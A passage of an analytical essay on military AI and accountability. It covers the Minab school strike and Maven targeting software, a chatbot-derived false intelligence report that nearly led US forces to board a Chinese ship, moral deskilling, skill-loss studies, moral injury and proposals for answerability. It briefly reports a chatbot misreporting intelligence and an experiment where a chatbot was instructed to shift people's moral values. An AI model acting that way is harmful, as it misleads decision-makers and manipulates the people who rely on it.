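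This would be a slightly different kind of automation bias from the one in the experiments, where people followed a machine's advice against their own first judgment. In this case, they may have taken the absence of a warning to mean that somebody, or something, had checked.

Outdated databases have caused wrongful strikes before, so there is a strong case against blaming AI for the original error. In an interview cited by The Decoder, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said that nothing excuses a command for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. The skills needed to catch the mistake were therefore in short supply before the software arrived. But faster software may still have mattered, because it let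 a depleted staff forward more targets than they could check.

The public doesn't know who approved the strike on the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that "the final decision is always made by a human" (Harding, 2026, *AI at war in Iran*). He was giving a general assurance about the campaign, and Petraeus was expressing a belief. We can't tell from either statement what the person who approved the target saw, how long they had to decide, or whether anyone had told them that the intelligence was old.

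### Who has explained the Minab strike?

The Pentagon questioned the people involved. An NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026) described plans to interview everyone from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike. CNN's sources said Central Command then "locked down" the information from these interviews, so only a handful of officers could see it. Commanders who were still bombing Iran could not learn from it.

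The sources also complained that the Pentagon had not ordered the third stage of its usual assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official gave CNN the reasonable defence that the strike clearly needed an independent investigation, which was meant to replace that stage. The investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, but the military needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. One of CNN's sources replied that both reviews could have happened at once.

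The Pentagon has released very little about its investigation of the Iran school strike. In May, Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In July, members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). At the start of that month, the administration had still not directly accepted blame (Associated Press, 2026). President Trump had first suggested that Iran was responsible. The findings were still unpublished in late October.

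The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was behind the strikes on the school and on a sports facility, and that the strikes were war crimes, according to Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). This is an official conclusion from outside the chain of command, but "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would need. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues more narrowly that relying on outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, which doesn't require anyone to have intended to hit a school.

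So far, no junior officer has publicly taken the blame for Minab as its moral crumple zone. Journalists have instead blamed a combination of databases, staff cuts, the pace of the campaign and the software. This is probably more accurate than blaming one careless operator. It also lets the people responsible for each factor blame the others, and the families still don't know who owes them an explanation.

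Palantir has since added features to Maven that re-review the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies that people missed. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* reports that Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Such checks might well have caught the playground, but they might also make staff more confident that the software will catch similar errors in future.

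### A false report about a ship

During the same war, the US military nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of an analyst's mistake. A false intelligence report, which circulated in the spring, claimed that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN first reported the incident on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

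*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the fullest summary of the incident. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the evidence more closely and stopped the operation.

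CNN relied on four anonymous people. One said the episode "almost started a war", which is that person's judgment of what China would have done. CNN couldn't find out what the ship was carrying, and Keating points out that nobody has explained publicly how the officials discovered the error. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports no immediate reply from Central Command.

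The formal chain of command had not changed. A human analyst still wrote to officers, who made the decisions. But the familiar format suggested to them that an analyst had weighed the evidence in the usual way. If a commander had asked him why he believed the cargo was nuclear, he might have had little to add to the chatbot's output. Software can therefore replace an adviser's analysis while he remains in his post, and the people who rely on him may not notice.

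Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now runs wargames at Stanford, told Keating that there have always been bad intelligence officers who don't question where their data comes from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident and much harder to see where the data came from. Like everyone else outside the military, she knows the case only from the press.

In the case of the Chinese ship, somebody did ask questions. Boarding a Chinese ship is rare and obviously dangerous, which gave officials a strong reason to re-examine the evidence. The school was one of more than 1,000 targets that day. This difference is probably part of why the two cases ended differently, though the public evidence is too thin to prove it. An army that speeds up routine strikes may still question exceptional operations but lose the habit of questioning the routine strikes, which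 cause most of the deaths.

### What outsiders can't find out

The published evidence is mainly about data, deadlines and software, with very little about whether people in these units argued with each other, took each other's doubts seriously or expected to explain themselves afterwards. Armies have good reason to classify targeting records, since an enemy could use them to hide. Conversations within a unit are even harder to study, because many were never written down and someone who describes them to a journalist may lose their career.

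This affects which stories reach the public. People who speak anonymously are often unhappy with what they saw, so they tend to make relations in a unit look worse than they were. Official spokespeople make those relations look better because they describe how a procedure is supposed to work. A headquarters where officers use such software and still question each other every day probably wouldn't lead to a leak or an inquiry.

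Even a simple comparison of units with and without AI may be impossible. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes a US military spokesperson who said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes. If that is true, investigators can't reliably tell which past strikes used AI. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026) examined early US experiments with Maven in Somalia. It found no evidence that the software had reduced civilian harm, and reports that harm increased when the military introduced it. More intense fighting or looser rules could also explain the increase, so the finding is better evidence against the promise of safer targeting than it is evidence that AI caused the deaths.

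Secrecy also hides whether anyone was punished. The US military did say how many people it had disciplined for the Kunduz hospital attack. CNN's sources said in July that the Minab investigation would help determine fault, but without its findings the public can't tell whether the military has disciplined anyone. The public also doesn't know what happened to the analyst who wrote the report on the ship. Armies sometimes discipline people privately, so people may have been punished without any announcement. But only those who hear about a private reprimand can learn from it, and it does nothing for the victims' families.

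The Minab interviews may be the best existing evidence on how a targeting staff works with such software. Investigators could have asked who noticed how old the intelligence was, whom they told, and what they thought Maven was checking. If investigators did ask, a few officers at the command that carried out the strike have the answers.

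## Does long reliance on machines weaken moral judgment?

People usually learn of a wrongful strike within hours or days. But if the officers who choose targets slowly got worse at judging them, people might not notice for years, because the software would keep producing lists and the officers would keep approving them. Shannon Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, calls this loss of skill "moral deskilling". Sociologists had used "deskilling" to describe how machinists' skills lost value when factories bought automated tools.

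### Why supervisors might never become good judges

Vallor starts from Aristotle's view that people become honest by practising honesty. At first they need someone honest to imitate. With practice they learn when, how and to whom to tell the truth. A virtue is more than a skill, since a person may know what honesty requires and still lie. But the skill is necessary, because someone who wants to do right but has never learned how will often fail.

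Soldiers likewise have to practise deciding when to use force, against whom and how much. If machines make those decisions, soldiers lose that practice and the corrections of more experienced people. They also have less to discuss in the critical discussion that MacIntyre thought moral agents need.

Vallor argues that keeping a human on the loop doesn't prevent moral judgment from weakening. Suppose software defends a government network and needs a supervisor's permission to counter-attack whenever it detects an intruder. To overrule it sensibly, she has to know what a proportionate response would be. People learn this by making many similar decisions and hearing from experts when they get one wrong. The first supervisors may have learned this way before the software arrived, but their successors will not have.

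A supervisor who reviews hundreds of requests may also be practising moral judgment. If she later finds out which of her answers were mistaken, she might learn faster than an officer who used to make ten such decisions a year. Vallor expects her to have too little time for that. She may get a fraction of a second for each veto or have to watch dozens of drones at once, which could leave her less discretion than an air traffic controller. So the argument depends heavily on how fast the work goes and whether anyone tells her about her mistakes. Vallor accepts that whether a technology deskills people is "an empirical question", and notes that computers freed many office workers from filing and copying for more demanding work.

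Soldiers in combat have rarely had much time for moral reflection, but Vallor argues that it still takes a great deal of moral knowledge to keep a military operation from descending into chaos. She adds that experts can see quickly what to do only because they have practised. If she is right, practising beforehand matters more when soldiers have less time to decide.

Vallor would regret the loss of human moral judgment even if machines made better decisions, much as people would regret losing the ability to make beautiful things by hand. The comparison is not very persuasive, because losing a craft kills nobody, and civilians would have good reason to prefer an accurate machine to a virtuous soldier who makes more mistakes. Vallor grants that lower civilian casualties would have to count. She gives a better reason for regret when she claims that societies can treat soldiers as professionals,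 and welcome them home, partly because they expect soldiers to show restraint.

Vallor mostly fears that soldiers will get too little practice in moral judgment. Schwarz, in *Silicon Valley Goes to War*, fears that the practice they get will teach them to approach moral questions as engineering problems with a best solution. One of her examples is the "ethical governor", prototype software by the roboticists Ronald Arkin and Patrick Ulam. It checks a planned attack against the laws of war and the rules of engagement, then displays whether firing is permitted. The operator can click for an explanation, and two operators together can override a refusal. Schwarz objects that the display would not help if the software had mistaken a man laying down his weapon for a fighter, or if somebody had set the acceptable number of civilian deaths too high.

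*Tools of war and virtue* (Hovd, 2023) retells a story that shows what else such a display could miss. In 2004 Paul Scharre was with a US Army sniper team near the Afghanistan-Pakistan border. A girl of about five or six came towards them with some goats, acting as a spotter for Taliban fighters. None of the soldiers suggested shooting her, although she counted as a combatant under the laws of war and a program that checked only those laws might have permitted it.

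Schwarz borrows the phrase "ethical muscle memory" from the military ethicist David Whetham, who holds that people find it easier to do right in situations they have already thought through. She expects this memory to waste away in operators who see the world mainly through screens. The prediction is reasonable, but she offers no measurements to support it. A refusal from the governor might also prompt operators to think about something they would have overlooked.

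### Can institutions deskill people by themselves?

Hovd doubts that soldiers learn moral judgment in war at all. In the My Lai massacre of 16 March 1968, US soldiers murdered between 347 and 504 unarmed people in the Vietnamese village of Son My. Hugh Thompson, supporting the operation in an observation helicopter, realised what was happening and landed between the troops and fleeing civilians. Vallor regards him as a model of military virtue, but Hovd points to his life before the army. Thompson came from a family in Georgia that valued integrity and denounced racism, and he had been a Boy Scout and active in the Episcopal church.

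Hovd thinks Vallor's argument works only if military virtue is a separate kind of virtue that people can acquire only in war. He finds this implausible because the average soldier sees too little combat to form any habits from it. A separate military virtue would also undermine civilian control of the army, since civilians could not understand the standards they were supposed to judge it by.

In her 2013 paper, Vallor requires only that supervisors have practised decisions of the same or a similar kind. In a later article, which Hovd quotes, she goes further and writes that words like "courage" can be more than "empty slogans" only in war. Hovd's objection defeats only the stronger claim. Hugh Thompson's upbringing may explain why he cared about the villagers, but not how he could tell a massacre from a battle. He had to see what was happening and understand it. A supervisor who sees only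 scores might never be able to tell the difference, however good her upbringing.

In Hovd's own account of deskilling, new technology can make officers' skills less useful by changing what their army is able to do. Hovd compares this to a rule change in basketball. In 1951 and again in 1964, the American professional league widened the lane in front of the basket, which reduced the advantage of very tall players. Those players were as good as before at everything they had practised, but their skills won them fewer games.

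Hovd's main example is drones. They made air strikes cheaper and removed the risk to pilots, so the United States could carry out many more of them. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser under President Obama, argued that nothing about the technology broke the laws of war, and that the country had long used air strikes against enemy leaders. Hovd objects that this argument ignores scale. Killing one commander from the air differs from keeping armed drones above a population for years, and people who judge each strike carefully may never ask whether there should be so many. He concludes that leaders are more at risk of deskilling than operators, because leaders are responsible for the whole campaign.

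This explains how an army's judgment could get worse without any change in its members' characters. It also fits the opening of the campaign against Iran, when staff had far less time for checks than in earlier wars. But it answers only part of Vallor's worry. The rest now applies to senior leaders, because armies promote them from among junior officers. If those officers have spent ten years approving recommendations, it is unclear where they would learn to question the size of a campaign. Vallor also accepts that institutions can deskill soldiers without any machine, for example by having them follow legalistic templates and decision trees instead of reasoning for themselves.

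If Vallor is right, an officer who has relied on software for years will judge worse without it than she did before she started using it. On Hovd's account, she should judge about as well as before once the old conditions return, just as the tall players would have done about as well as before if the league had narrowed the lane again.

### Judging software by its effect on commanders

In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, apply Aristotle to decision-support systems. They argue that an army should judge such software by how it affects commanders' practical wisdom as well as by its results. Practical wisdom, which Aristotle called *phronesis*, is the ability to work out what to do in a particular situation that no rule fully covers. People acquire it by deliberating repeatedly, and a commander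 who accepts recommendations without thinking forms a habit of deferring instead. Software could therefore make her a worse commander even if it reduces bias and error.

Ringquist and Thompson don't want armies to give up the software, and say that a commander who ignored a useful tool would lack prudence. They are less convincing when they compare reliance on it to *akrasia*, or weakness of will, which means acting against one's own better judgment. If a commander accepts a recommendation because the software is more likely than she is to be right about who is in a house, she is following her better judgment.

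They also don't settle how much an army should give up to protect its commanders' judgment. Suppose, with invented figures, that a commander misjudges 10 targets in 100 by herself and 5 in 100 with software, and that years of reliance raise her unaided error rate to 20 in 100. If she has to make a tenth of her decisions without the software, she will misjudge 6.5 in 100 overall, still fewer than 10. Reliance will increase her overall errors only if she has to make more than a third of her decisions without the software.

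This calculation seems to favour the software, but it assumes that the software's error rate stays at 5 per cent. If the rate is low partly because she catches some of the software's mistakes, it will rise as she gets worse at catching them, while everything still appears to be working. The calculation also covers only decisions that the software can make, not whether she should be attacking the town at all.

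In *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?*, Johnson (2026) examines strategic decisions. Johnson argues that decision-support systems speed up events and make people more likely to trust them too much or treat them as human, and that this can weaken moral agency when the stakes are highest. Johnson proposes building ethical considerations into the systems, combining virtue ethics with fixed prohibitions and attention to consequences. The proposal also draws on exemplarism, the view that people learn virtue from admirable role models.

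Crises pose a problem for any argument that rests on practice, since hardly anyone can practise responding to a real nuclear attack. Officers who face such a crisis have to draw on judgment they developed elsewhere, as Hovd would expect. Petrov, the Soviet officer who reported a missile warning as a malfunction, partly credited his civilian education. Role models may matter more in such cases, because an officer can at least study what Petrov did. Vallor doubts that machines could serve as role models for people, since they work too fast and too differently from us.

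### What happens to other skills

There is very little evidence on whether any of this is happening. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that work on moral deskilling consists mainly of conceptual papers and narrative reviews. But researchers have measured other skills, and the best studies are of colonoscopies in which software highlights suspicious spots while a doctor searches the bowel for growths that could become cancer.

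In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of Polish doctors who had begun to use such software routinely. Before the change, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without the software. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, was surprised by the result and guessed that overreliance was part of the reason (Fortune, 2025). *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) treats the finding as a signal that needs further testing, because a before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effects of other changes over the same period.

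A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the percentage of examinations in which they found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
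|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| 6 experienced | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

The less experienced doctors found more growths with the software. Their final rate looks higher than their first, mostly because the doctors who found more growths did a larger share of the final examinations. The difference almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each one. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed. The doctors seem more like Hovd's basketball players than Vallor's supervisors, since their performance rose and fell with the conditions. But most of them used the software for only about 100 to 300 examinations, and three of the less experienced ones did 25 or fewer after its removal. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a different study, also calls the evidence reassuring.

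How learners use AI seems to greatly affect how much they learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares several experiments. In one, by Shen and Tamkin, software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17 per cent lower on a later quiz. The drop was largest among those who delegated the work to the AI, while those who engaged with the material tended to retain what they had learned. In another, by Contractor and Reyes, access to an assistant improved people's later unaided test scores. The gains were concentrated among those who had asked it to explain concepts, and those who had used it to generate text lost their gains when they had to work alone. Participants chose how to use the AI, so those who delegated may have been less motivated to begin with.

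The same problem affects *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), in which people who asked for help with logic puzzles did worse once the help was gone. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 competitive programmers, adds that people who let AI replace practice can produce the same work as people who use it to support practice. Similarly, if two lieutenants submitted equally good target lists, an army would have difficulty telling from the lists which one had asked a model for the answer and which had asked it for the evidence against each target.

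It is hard to say how far these results apply to moral judgment. A decline would be harder to detect, because no test can confirm that a strike was worth the risk to people living nearby, as a laboratory can confirm that a growth was an adenoma. But unlike colonoscopy, moral judgment is also practised outside work, and an officer makes such judgments about her children, friends and neighbours every day. That should protect her to some extent, unless MacIntyre is right that people keep the standards of home and work separate.

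Some experiments measure AI's influence on people's moral judgments rather than its effect on their ability to judge. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Their judgments moved in the intended direction, and had moved further two weeks later. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) likewise suggests that an AI's stated reasons can shape people's moral judgments. These changes do not necessarily mean that people became worse at moral thinking, since a good argument from a friend can also change someone's mind.

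A direct test could use the Norwegian design. Researchers would ask officers to judge difficult cases without software before they started using it, and similar cases, again without software, several years later. Examiners who didn't know when each answer was written would assess what the officers had noticed and missed. The study would also need a comparison group of officers who had kept their human analysts, because judgment changes with age and rank anyway.

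### Will machines spare soldiers moral injury?

Vallor and Schwarz worry that soldiers who work with machines will lose some of their moral sensitivity, while others worry that soldiers will keep it and suffer as a result. The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay coined the term "moral injury" while treating veterans of the Vietnam War, because post-traumatic stress disorder didn't seem to explain what was wrecking their lives. The disorder centres on fear, with symptoms such as flashbacks and a tendency to startle, whereas moral injury centres on guilt, shame and a loss of trust. Shay applied the term to soldiers whose leaders had betrayed what was right, and later researchers extended it to soldiers troubled by what they had done or failed to prevent.

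Scharre, the former sniper, has written that fewer soldiers would presumably suffer in this way if autonomous weapons did the killing. For this reason, Massimiliano Cappuccio, Jai Galliott and Fady Alnajjar consider it ethically imperative to use such weapons in place of people.

Jonathan Alexander, a US Navy officer, disputes this hope in *Conscientious Centaurs*. He argues that an operator may become "morally enmeshed" with a machine and feel responsible for what it does, even if she didn't choose the target. He draws first on the philosopher Bruno Latour, who held that a person and a tool form a new unit when they act together. Latour uses a plural verb to make the point, writing that a chimpanzee plus a stick "reach" a banana. Alexander sees a similar idea in the creed US Marines recite about their rifles, "We will become part of each other." He admits that this argument is not conclusive,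 and a choice of grammar doesn't show what an operator will feel.

He also cites research on soldiers who used bomb-disposal robots in Iraq and Afghanistan. They named the robots, held something like funerals for destroyed ones, and asked technicians to repair a damaged robot instead of replacing its parts. A few risked their lives to protect one. The soldiers were clearly attached to their robots, but they were not reported to feel guilty about anything a robot had done. A soldier who thought of a weapon as a comrade might just as easily blame it for what it did as feel guilty himself.

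The comparison with command is more persuasive. A company commander can't control what each Marine does in combat, yet she may feel responsible if one of them murders a prisoner. People who launch autonomous weapons might likewise feel responsible for a wrongful attack, as the pilot Claude Eatherly did for Hiroshima.

The experiments on felt responsibility seem to be only weak evidence against Alexander. Cadets rated themselves less responsible when software advised them, but they still considered themselves largely responsible, and they gave their ratings within minutes, about imaginary deaths. The psychotherapist Edward Tick, whom Alexander quotes, says that troops who fight at a distance may not come to terms with what they did until long after their service. Galliott, despite the hope he shares with Cappuccio, has suggested that machines could also cause moral injury by leaving an operator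 too little power to prevent a killing that goes against her values.

Drone crews are the closest real-world comparison. A former commander at the main US drone base said the fighting was "18 inches away", the distance from the crew to the screen, whereas early critics had expected killing by remote control to feel like a video game. Alexander cites a study by Jean Otto and Bryant Webber that found no significant difference between drone pilots and pilots of crewed aircraft in rates of mental health diagnoses, including post-traumatic stress disorder, depression and anxiety. A review by Rajiv Saini and colleagues, however, reports more psychiatric symptoms among drone crews.

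So physical distance doesn't reliably protect people. These studies are weaker evidence about moral injury, which is a different condition from the ones Otto and Webber counted. Drone crews also work long shifts and face other strains that could make them ill. More importantly, they choose to fire and often watch their targets for a long time first. Someone who launches an autonomous swarm may do neither. If watching causes the harm, that person might be spared most of it.

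### Is guilt a cost to reduce?

Even if machines could spare soldiers guilt, it isn't obvious that armies should want them to. The argument for sparing them is that moral injury can lead to drinking, broken relationships and suicide, and an operator's suffering doesn't bring back the people killed. Scharre accepts that, judged purely by consequences, a world with less moral injury would be better.

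Yet he also writes, "Someone should bear the moral burden of war." An example from the philosopher Bernard Williams helps explain why. A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame him, but we would think something was wrong with him if he felt no worse than a bystander. The philosopher David Sussman adds that other people should try to persuade the driver that he isn't to blame, and that he should resist them for a while. On this view, seeing oneself as responsible partly means feeling guilt or something close to it. Strawson's view that guilt and resentment go together also suggests this.

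The two answers conflict less if we separate guilt from moral injury. An operator who feels guilty about a wrongful strike may try to find out who died, tell her superiors that they chose the area badly, and refuse to launch similar strikes. Her guilt could therefore save lives, and a purely utilitarian calculation should include that benefit. Moral injury tends to have the opposite effect, because people who suffer from it often avoid and distrust others, and so lose the company of those who could question or reassure them. An army therefore has good reason to prevent moral injury but much less reason to prevent guilt.

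Sussman's driver also needs other people who know what happened and can tell him he was not at fault. An operator whose unit never discusses its strikes has nobody who can do this for her. A chaplain or a psychologist may help, but if the strike is secret she may not be allowed to describe it to them, and they can't credibly tell her she did nothing wrong if they don't know what she did.

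## What could keep people answerable to one another?

Most proposals for keeping humans responsible try to preserve a person's control over the machine. When software replaces a commander's analyst, she also loses a colleague who asks for her reasons and has to give his own, and fewer proposals try to preserve that. The two kinds of proposal can be told apart by imagining an army that carries one out in full. If nobody in that army would ever have to explain a decision to a colleague, the proposal might still make strikes more accurate, but the only change in how people relate to one another would be an added signature.

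A company can easily remove such a colleague, as Uber did before one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. As Devitt recounts, Uber originally put two people in each car, a driver and someone who looked out for hazards and discussed them with the driver. The company cut this to one person in 2017, the year before the crash, and the driver in the crash was on her phone. Nobody knows whether a second person would have seen the pedestrian in time, but they would probably have noticed the phone. A rule requiring a human in the loop would have allowed either arrangement.

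### Dividing the work

In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) propose dividing work on the principle that humans make all the moral decisions. They count any decision that affects human values, such as safety or privacy, as a moral one. A machine may still carry out a decision that a person made earlier, as a torpedo does when it hits the ship a crew targeted. To apply this principle, they offer "team design patterns", reusable plans for who does which task and when.

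In one pattern, a drone searches an area at low altitude by itself while an operator watches for anything that raises a moral question. If civilians appear, she takes over. Flying low makes the search more thorough but invades their privacy, so she decides which matters more and keeps the drone low or sends it higher.

The handover is the weak point. The operator has to notice the civilians, but people's attention drifts when they watch a machine that seldom requires intervention. She also has to know enough about the situation to take over without warning. In another version, the software is designed to alert her to morally sensitive moments but leave the decision to her. She then doesn't have to keep watching, but she may come to assume that nothing is wrong unless she gets an alert.

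In another pattern, the operator decides before the flight that the drone may not fly low over civilians, and the drone obeys. She has more time to think but knows less about what the drone will find, so van Diggelen and colleagues would usually decide as much as possible beforehand and leave room for late changes. They also describe a version in which several people make the advance decision together. This version helps relations between people most, because they have to work out the decision with each other, whereas in the others an operator could complete the mission without discussing it with anyone.

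There is no evidence yet that the patterns work. Van Diggelen and colleagues invited eight soldiers to walk on a treadmill through a virtual town after an explosion, alongside unarmed robot dogs, but the exercise did not yet include any particular pattern. Some soldiers said that control was important but shouldn't mean approving many of the robot's actions. They also felt less in control when they couldn't see what the robot was doing. After a workshop a week later, the researchers concluded that briefings and debriefings would probably be very important. Debriefing is an old military custom in which people ask each other what they did and why. An army would not need to buy anything to hold one after a day of approving targets.

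### Asking when the feeling stopped

Devitt's tools are for finding out how software has already affected the people using it. One extends the critical decision method, in which an interviewer takes someone step by step through a decision she made. Devitt adds questions about whether the person felt responsible, free to apply her own considerations and capable of making the decision. For example, the interviewer would ask, "At what decision points did you feel responsible?" and, if the feeling stopped, would ask her to describe precisely when.

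An officer who had approved a strike on a family's house might say that she felt responsible for the first ten targets that morning, but that as the list grew she started to look only at the scores. Her answer would be more useful than a rating from −100 to 100, because her superiors could learn from it what to change. It would also help them distinguish an officer who had stopped caring from one who cared but felt unable to do anything.

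How well the questions keep people answerable depends largely on who hears the answers. If only a researcher hears them, the officer has explained herself to a stranger who may never see her again. If her commander hears them, he may have to explain why the list was so long, but she may be less frank with the person who writes her appraisals. A unit could try having the interviewer report the answers without names and requiring the commander to respond to everyone. Devitt reports no trial of the questions, so it isn't known whether asking them changes how a unit works.

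The other tool is a checklist of risks that AI poses to workers, which researchers developed for the workplace-safety authorities in New South Wales. Devitt gives military examples of its entries:

- **Overconfidence.** People may relax their precautions after a trial without incidents.
- **Use for the wrong purpose.** A tool built to spot civilians passing through an area might end up helping to target everyone who moves there.
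- **No independent check.** Staff may have no way to verify orders drafted by a language model before passing them along the chain of command.

The research behind the checklist also noted that workers and managers may interact less if AI takes over managers' tasks, which is close to the loss that MacIntyre's account would predict. Although an army can fill in the checklist without any discussion, the checklist treats the officer's working conditions as a hazard that her employer has to deal with, and so directs questions at the people who set the pace of her work.

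There is some legal support for questioning decisions made in advance. Devitt quotes a 2013 UK Supreme Court judgment on the Ministry of Defence's duty of care. The court said that courts would more easily find fault with decisions about training or equipment made before deployment, when there was time to assess the risks, than with decisions made in the field. The case was about harm to soldiers, not civilians, but the same reasoning applies to a staffing plan that leaves 20 seconds per target.

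### Owning an outcome without being to blame

These tools can't prevent every mistake, and sometimes nobody will be at fault. Niël Conradie and Saskia Nagel argued in 2025 that people should often take responsibility for outcomes they couldn't fairly be blamed for, partly for the sake of their relations with others.

Suppose an inquiry clears the pilot whose drones mistook refugees for a military convoy, because she had no way of knowing about the mistake. She could still tell her unit, and the survivors if the army let her, that she fired the weapon, describe what she saw, and help find out how the drones went wrong. She could do all this without saying that she acted wrongly. The survivors would have someone to address, and her comrades would see that someone who has been cleared can still account for what she did.

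Making this compulsory would be difficult. If the army ordered pilots to take responsibility for their mistakes, survivors would soon receive scripted apologies. If it left the choice to each pilot, the careless would not volunteer. The most conscientious would, and they are probably also the most likely to suffer moral injury.

Mitja Sienknecht's idea of proxy responsibility covers cases where the machine's part is larger. It means that someone takes responsibility for the decisions of a machine or another actor that can't bear responsibility itself. Parents do something similar when they apologise for a window their small child has broken.

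If a general announced in advance that she would answer for everything her army's autonomous weapons did, the family of someone killed by mistake would know whom to ask. But she could tell them little unless she could question the people who had tested the weapon and chosen where to send it. She would also need the power to withdraw it. Without these powers, she would be a moral crumple zone despite her rank, taking the blame for failures she had little control over.

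A more serious objection is that people who volunteer to take responsibility may let their superiors escape it. After the US attack on the hospital in Kunduz, a general, the aircrew and the Special Forces team on the ground received punishments that included removal from command, letters of reprimand, counselling and retraining. Médecins Sans Frontières, which ran the hospital, had asked who in the chain of command was ultimately responsible for the 42 deaths. According to a 2021 book by Jessica Donati, which Devitt quotes, nobody answered. If a member of the aircrew had publicly taken full responsibility, the army would have found that question even easier to ignore.

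Seumas Miller's account of joint responsibility implies that one person's admission doesn't reduce what the others must answer for. In practice, though, journalists and inquiries may lose interest once someone has confessed. So an officer who takes responsibility for an outcome should also be able to say what conditions she worked under and get a reply from whoever set them. It would help if senior people spoke first, since a lieutenant risks less by describing her part after a general has described his.

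### People between the makers and the users

Before the strike on the school in Minab, some staff apparently expected the Maven software to catch outdated intelligence, while its maker, Palantir, did not consider this its job. Ideally, somebody would have discovered the misunderstanding before the campaign began. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) calls the people who do such work integrators. They are the engineers, project managers, lawyers and human-factors experts who fit a system into an existing organisation, and they have to understand both its developers and its users, who may understand little about each other.

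The paper gives a historical example of this work going badly. In 1942 American codebreakers suspected that "AF" in Japanese naval messages stood for Midway, so they broadcast a false report that the island was short of water. The Japanese then reported that AF was short of water, which confirmed the guess, and they lost the battle that followed. Better-trained users would have varied their codewords.

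Integrators can help only if they can speak freely. Many users of these systems are generals or politicians, and an integrator may be a contractor whom they can overrule or dismiss. Müller and colleagues worry that integrators will therefore keep quiet about problems. They recommend mandatory training, contract conditions that reflect how critical the job is to safety, and facilitated discussions between integrators and users during the system's introduction and throughout its use. The discussions are the most promising of these measures, because they would give a junior specialist a recognised occasion to tell a general that his staff are misusing a system.

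The proposal is conceptual and concerns decisions to go to war, where there are fewer users and usually more time than in targeting. The first of its ten principles is to ask whether anyone should build or use the system at all. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, Schwarz likewise thinks that asking whether current practice is leading to a more violent future is more important than asking how to make weapons comply with the law. But an integrator's job usually exists because somebody has already decided to introduce the system, so it is awkward for her to answer that they shouldn't have.

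### Names, records and planted errors

Armies could also try to make approvals more meaningful. In 2026, Aurelien Chateigner proposed named accountability roles and undisclosed tests. Naming someone does little by itself, since the officer with 20 seconds per target already has her name on every approval.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes what else a record could contain. Its proposal is for companies that develop advanced AI, but much of it would suit an army. Before anyone acts on a decision, the record would state who made it, who supplied the evidence, who challenged it and what they said, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. Someone would later add the outcome. An outside supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary. An organisation could classify the contents but not hide that the record existed.

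Under such a rule, the families in Minab would at least know who was answerable for the decision and whether anyone had challenged it. The supervisor could also learn from an absence of challenges. If staff approved 1,000 targets in a day without recording a single challenge, she would have good reason to visit them.

The public summary would leave out the challengers' names so that junior people could object without suffering for it. That protects them from publicity, but a lieutenant is probably more afraid of the commander, who heard her object. Staff might also start adding a token objection to each record, much as MacIntyre's officially approved protesters did. The supervisor would have to talk to people as well as read their entries.

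*When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) suggests that institutions identify the decisions for which a person must be able to explain the reasoning, respond to challenges and take responsibility for corrections. It also recommends stating what the AI did, not just that someone used it. This might have helped in the case of the Chinese ship that US forces nearly boarded. If the intelligence report had said that the claim about nuclear cargo came from a chatbot, its readers might have questioned the analyst before anyone sent aircraft. But the analyst would have had a reason to leave this out if disclosing it meant immediate punishment.

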